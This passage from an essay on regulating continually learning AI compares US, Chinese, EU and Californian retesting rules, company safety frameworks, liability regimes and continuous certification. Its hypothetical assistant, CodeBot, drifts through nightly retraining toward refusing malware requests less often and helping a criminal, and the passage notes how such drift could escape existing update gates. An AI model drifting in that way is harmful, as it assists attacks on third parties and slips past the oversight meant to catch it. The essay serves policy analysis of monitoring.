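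We can also learn little about chatbots from this experience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA reports that it has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none of them uses generative AI. Testers can check a device's measurement of a tumour against a right answer, but often there isn't one for the free text an assistant writes.

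### Stricter and looser medical rules

China's regulator, the NMPA, doesn't allow a medical device to learn in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the algorithm must give the same results for identical inputs. A growing store of notes would probably break this rule, just as a change to the weights would. Manufacturers can release retrained versions. A new algorithm normally needs a new review, but new training data needs one only if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant.

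Comparing each new version with the registered one prevents unreviewed drift from one release to the next. But relying on statistical significance has the same weakness as the no-detected-harm rule for update gates, because a harmful change is more likely to pass a smaller test. Suppose retraining lowers a device's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. A conventional test with 100 sick patients per version would detect the difference only about 19% of the time, compared with 92% for 1,000 sick patients per version. A manufacturer with little data could therefore treat a harmful change as minor. The fixed margin in FDA's alarm example avoids this problem because it is a non-inferiority rule.

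In September 2026, a UK commission recommended giving medical AI provisional approval, like a learner driver's L-plates, followed by monitoring throughout its life. Yesil (2026), in *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, supports the idea but fears that it would shift work from developers to hospitals that lack the staff and computer systems to do it. British manufacturers don't yet have to follow the commission's recommendations.

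### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including many medical devices and software that helps employers choose staff. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

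The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write "the assistant will adapt to its users' preferences", which could cover almost anything, including CodeBot becoming more likely to write malware. A useful description would limit the change, for example by requiring the failure rate to stay within half a percentage point of the release baseline.

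The definition refers to the initial assessment, so the natural reading is that a provider should measure all the change accumulated since then. The Act doesn't say how, and a provider who examined each update separately might never find a substantial one.

Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system ranked women lower and employers then hired fewer of them, training the system on those decisions would feed its original bias back into it. It is unclear whether "biased" also covers an assistant that learns to refuse less because refusals leave users less satisfied.

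Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. According to Mondaq, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies. This duty continues even when no change is large enough to trigger a new assessment.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

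European manufacturers often sell static models, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes to the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. The reform would add change control plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices. These plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee, and makers of the most innovative products often can't foresee how they will change.

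### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run. A nightly update by that developer therefore doesn't create a new model, and the developer's duties continue, including keeping the documentation up to date.

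Some developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. They agree to revise a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance after further training or when the model gains new tools. For their most capable models, they generally revise the report at least every six months.

A customer who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original was trained on 50 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million tokens of its own records every day. Since each token takes about the same amount of computation, the company would take about 4,600 years to reach the threshold, even if the Commission added all the updates together.

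The threshold spares small companies from duties meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. One training step on 32 harmless instructions made Bakman and colleagues' fragile models unsafe. In a Mint column, the lawyer Rahul Matthan describes a model of one billion weights whose ability rose with the SEAL method, from solving none of a set of puzzles to over 70%. Solving puzzles is far from a dangerous skill, but the result supports Matthan's point that a small model could learn a great deal while staying below any limit based on computing power.

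### What developers promise and US states demand

The large developers have their own rules for retesting. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it explains how that model affects the latest report. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, if they make earlier safety reports inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

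These triggers are mostly tied to increases in ability. If CodeBot became better at exploiting vulnerabilities, a trigger might apply, provided somebody measured the change. But if its skills stayed the same and it refused less often, the developer could conclude that no trigger applied. Anthropic's fixed schedule has an advantage here because a new report becomes due even when nobody has noticed a change.

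California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law largely lets developers decide what counts as substantially modified. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide, so outsiders can at least criticise their criteria. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

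### One assistant, updated every night

Suppose CodeBot runs on a model above California's threshold. Its developer retrains the shared weights every night, and the assistant keeps a growing file of notes for each customer. The developer also sells an edition that helps doctors read scans, which brings in the medical rules. The table applies the rules to both, and some answers are interpretations that no court or regulator has tested.

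| Rule | One nightly update | Six months of small updates | A growing file of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical rules | No new application if it follows an authorised plan | Compared with the original device under the plan | Needs to be in the plan if it could significantly affect diagnosis |
| Chinese medical rules | Not allowed as learning in use; separate releases may need review | New review if performance differs significantly from the registered version | Probably not allowed if it changes results |
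| EU high-risk rules (medical edition) | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test, with no stated method for adding changes up | Same test, since the Act covers the whole system |
| EU general-purpose rules | No new model | Still no new model; signatories may have to revise the safety report | Depends on how far it affects the model's risks |
| California | Report only if the modification is substantial | Depends on the developer's published criteria | Probably no report, since the model itself is unchanged |
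| Company frameworks | Retest mainly after a large gain in ability | Anthropic's scheduled report would fall due | Introducing memory might count, but filling it probably wouldn't |

The medical edition would face much closer control than the coding assistant, although both use the same model. The developer could update ordinary CodeBot every night for six months without any rule in the table clearly requiring a repeat of the release test. Growing memory is even easier to miss, because a rule written for models might not apply to it and no single note looks like a new version.

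A better rule would have the developer repeat the release test every six months, and whenever measurements of refusals or dangerous skills moved a set distance from the release baseline. Adding a new learning mechanism or new tools should also require a test, because either can change the assistant's behaviour before any drift accumulates.

### Who is liable for what a system learns

If CodeBot helps a criminal after a year of learning, a court may struggle to say who is responsible. Barez points out in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that liability law depends on identifying a decision somebody made. Good audit records would help trace the cause but wouldn't settle who should pay.

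In Mint, Matthan proposes dividing responsibility as the law did for electricity. The supplier is responsible for everything up to the meter, and the household for its own wiring and appliances. An AI developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and would then not be liable for what customers taught the model. Anyone who deployed a learning model would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, however careful they had been.

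Holding the customer strictly liable makes most sense for private learning. A law firm that trains its own copy on its own files chooses the material and benefits from the result, and nobody else can see what the copy has learned. Strict liability would give the firm a good reason to test it. The argument is much weaker for a shared model, because thousands of customers contribute to each update and the developer chooses the reward that turns their reactions into new behaviour. In CodeBot's case, the developer's decision to reward satisfaction caused the fault, and no single customer could have prevented it.

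Even with private learning, the developer decides how strongly experience changes the model. Later training could make a model unsafe even if the customer tested it thoroughly before deployment. Matthan requires safeguards that last, so much would depend on how a developer proved that they do. Long sandbox tests are the obvious evidence, but nobody has shown that they predict how a model will behave over months of real use.

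The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts that judge whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. For a model that its developer updates every night, this seems fairer than ending liability for new defects at release.

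### The case for and against continuous certification

Barez suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a system's behaviour as it changes. Safety reports would state how long their results should remain valid, and a system that drifted too far from its tested state would automatically be re-evaluated. He acknowledges that these ideas are not fully developed.

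A regulator can at least state a drift limit precisely. Suppose it allows CodeBot to fulfil at most 1% of malware requests, and the release test has shown a rate of no more than 0.1%. By the drift bound, the certificate could stand as long as the updated CodeBot's outcome differed from the release baseline's on less than 0.9% of prompts. The developer could show this at 95% confidence by testing 3,000 independent prompts and finding no more than 18 changed outcomes. If CodeBot exceeded the limit, it would need a new safety test because the old result would no longer support the certificate, though this wouldn't prove that CodeBot was unsafe.

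Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certified regions of weights could also serve as evidence for regulators. Developers would then not have to retest the certified score after each update, though so far this applies only to small models.

The strongest reason for continuous certification is that existing reporting systems can miss a slow decline in performance. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's database of adverse events can't capture such a decline because it isn't a reportable event. Insurers also have reason to want monitoring, since they have little history of AI losses from which to set prices. Mondaq expects some to require it before they offer cover, much as they require basic security controls for cyber insurance. Their policies could use measured drift to define what counts as a claim.

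Monitoring also creates a record that others can use against the developer. Mondaq predicts disputes over missing logs, ignored alerts and faults that were visible in the data before anyone acted. Developers might respond by measuring less, so any duty to monitor should specify what to record and penalise missing records.

Yesil's concern about hospitals also applies to regulators, who would need staff able to interpret a stream of results and decide quickly when to intervene. If regulators only received a dashboard from the developer, the certificate would look more up to date than the evidence behind it. Official tests would also have to run on read-only copies of the model.

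For a shared model, a regulator could approve the update gate in advance, as the FDA does, inspect a sample of updates and require a full test every six months. This would cost much less than supervising every change. The same approach wouldn't work for a million private copies, where the regulator could realistically certify only the learning mechanism and the developer's sampling programme. From such a certificate, a customer could infer that bad copies are probably rare, but not whether their own copy is bad.
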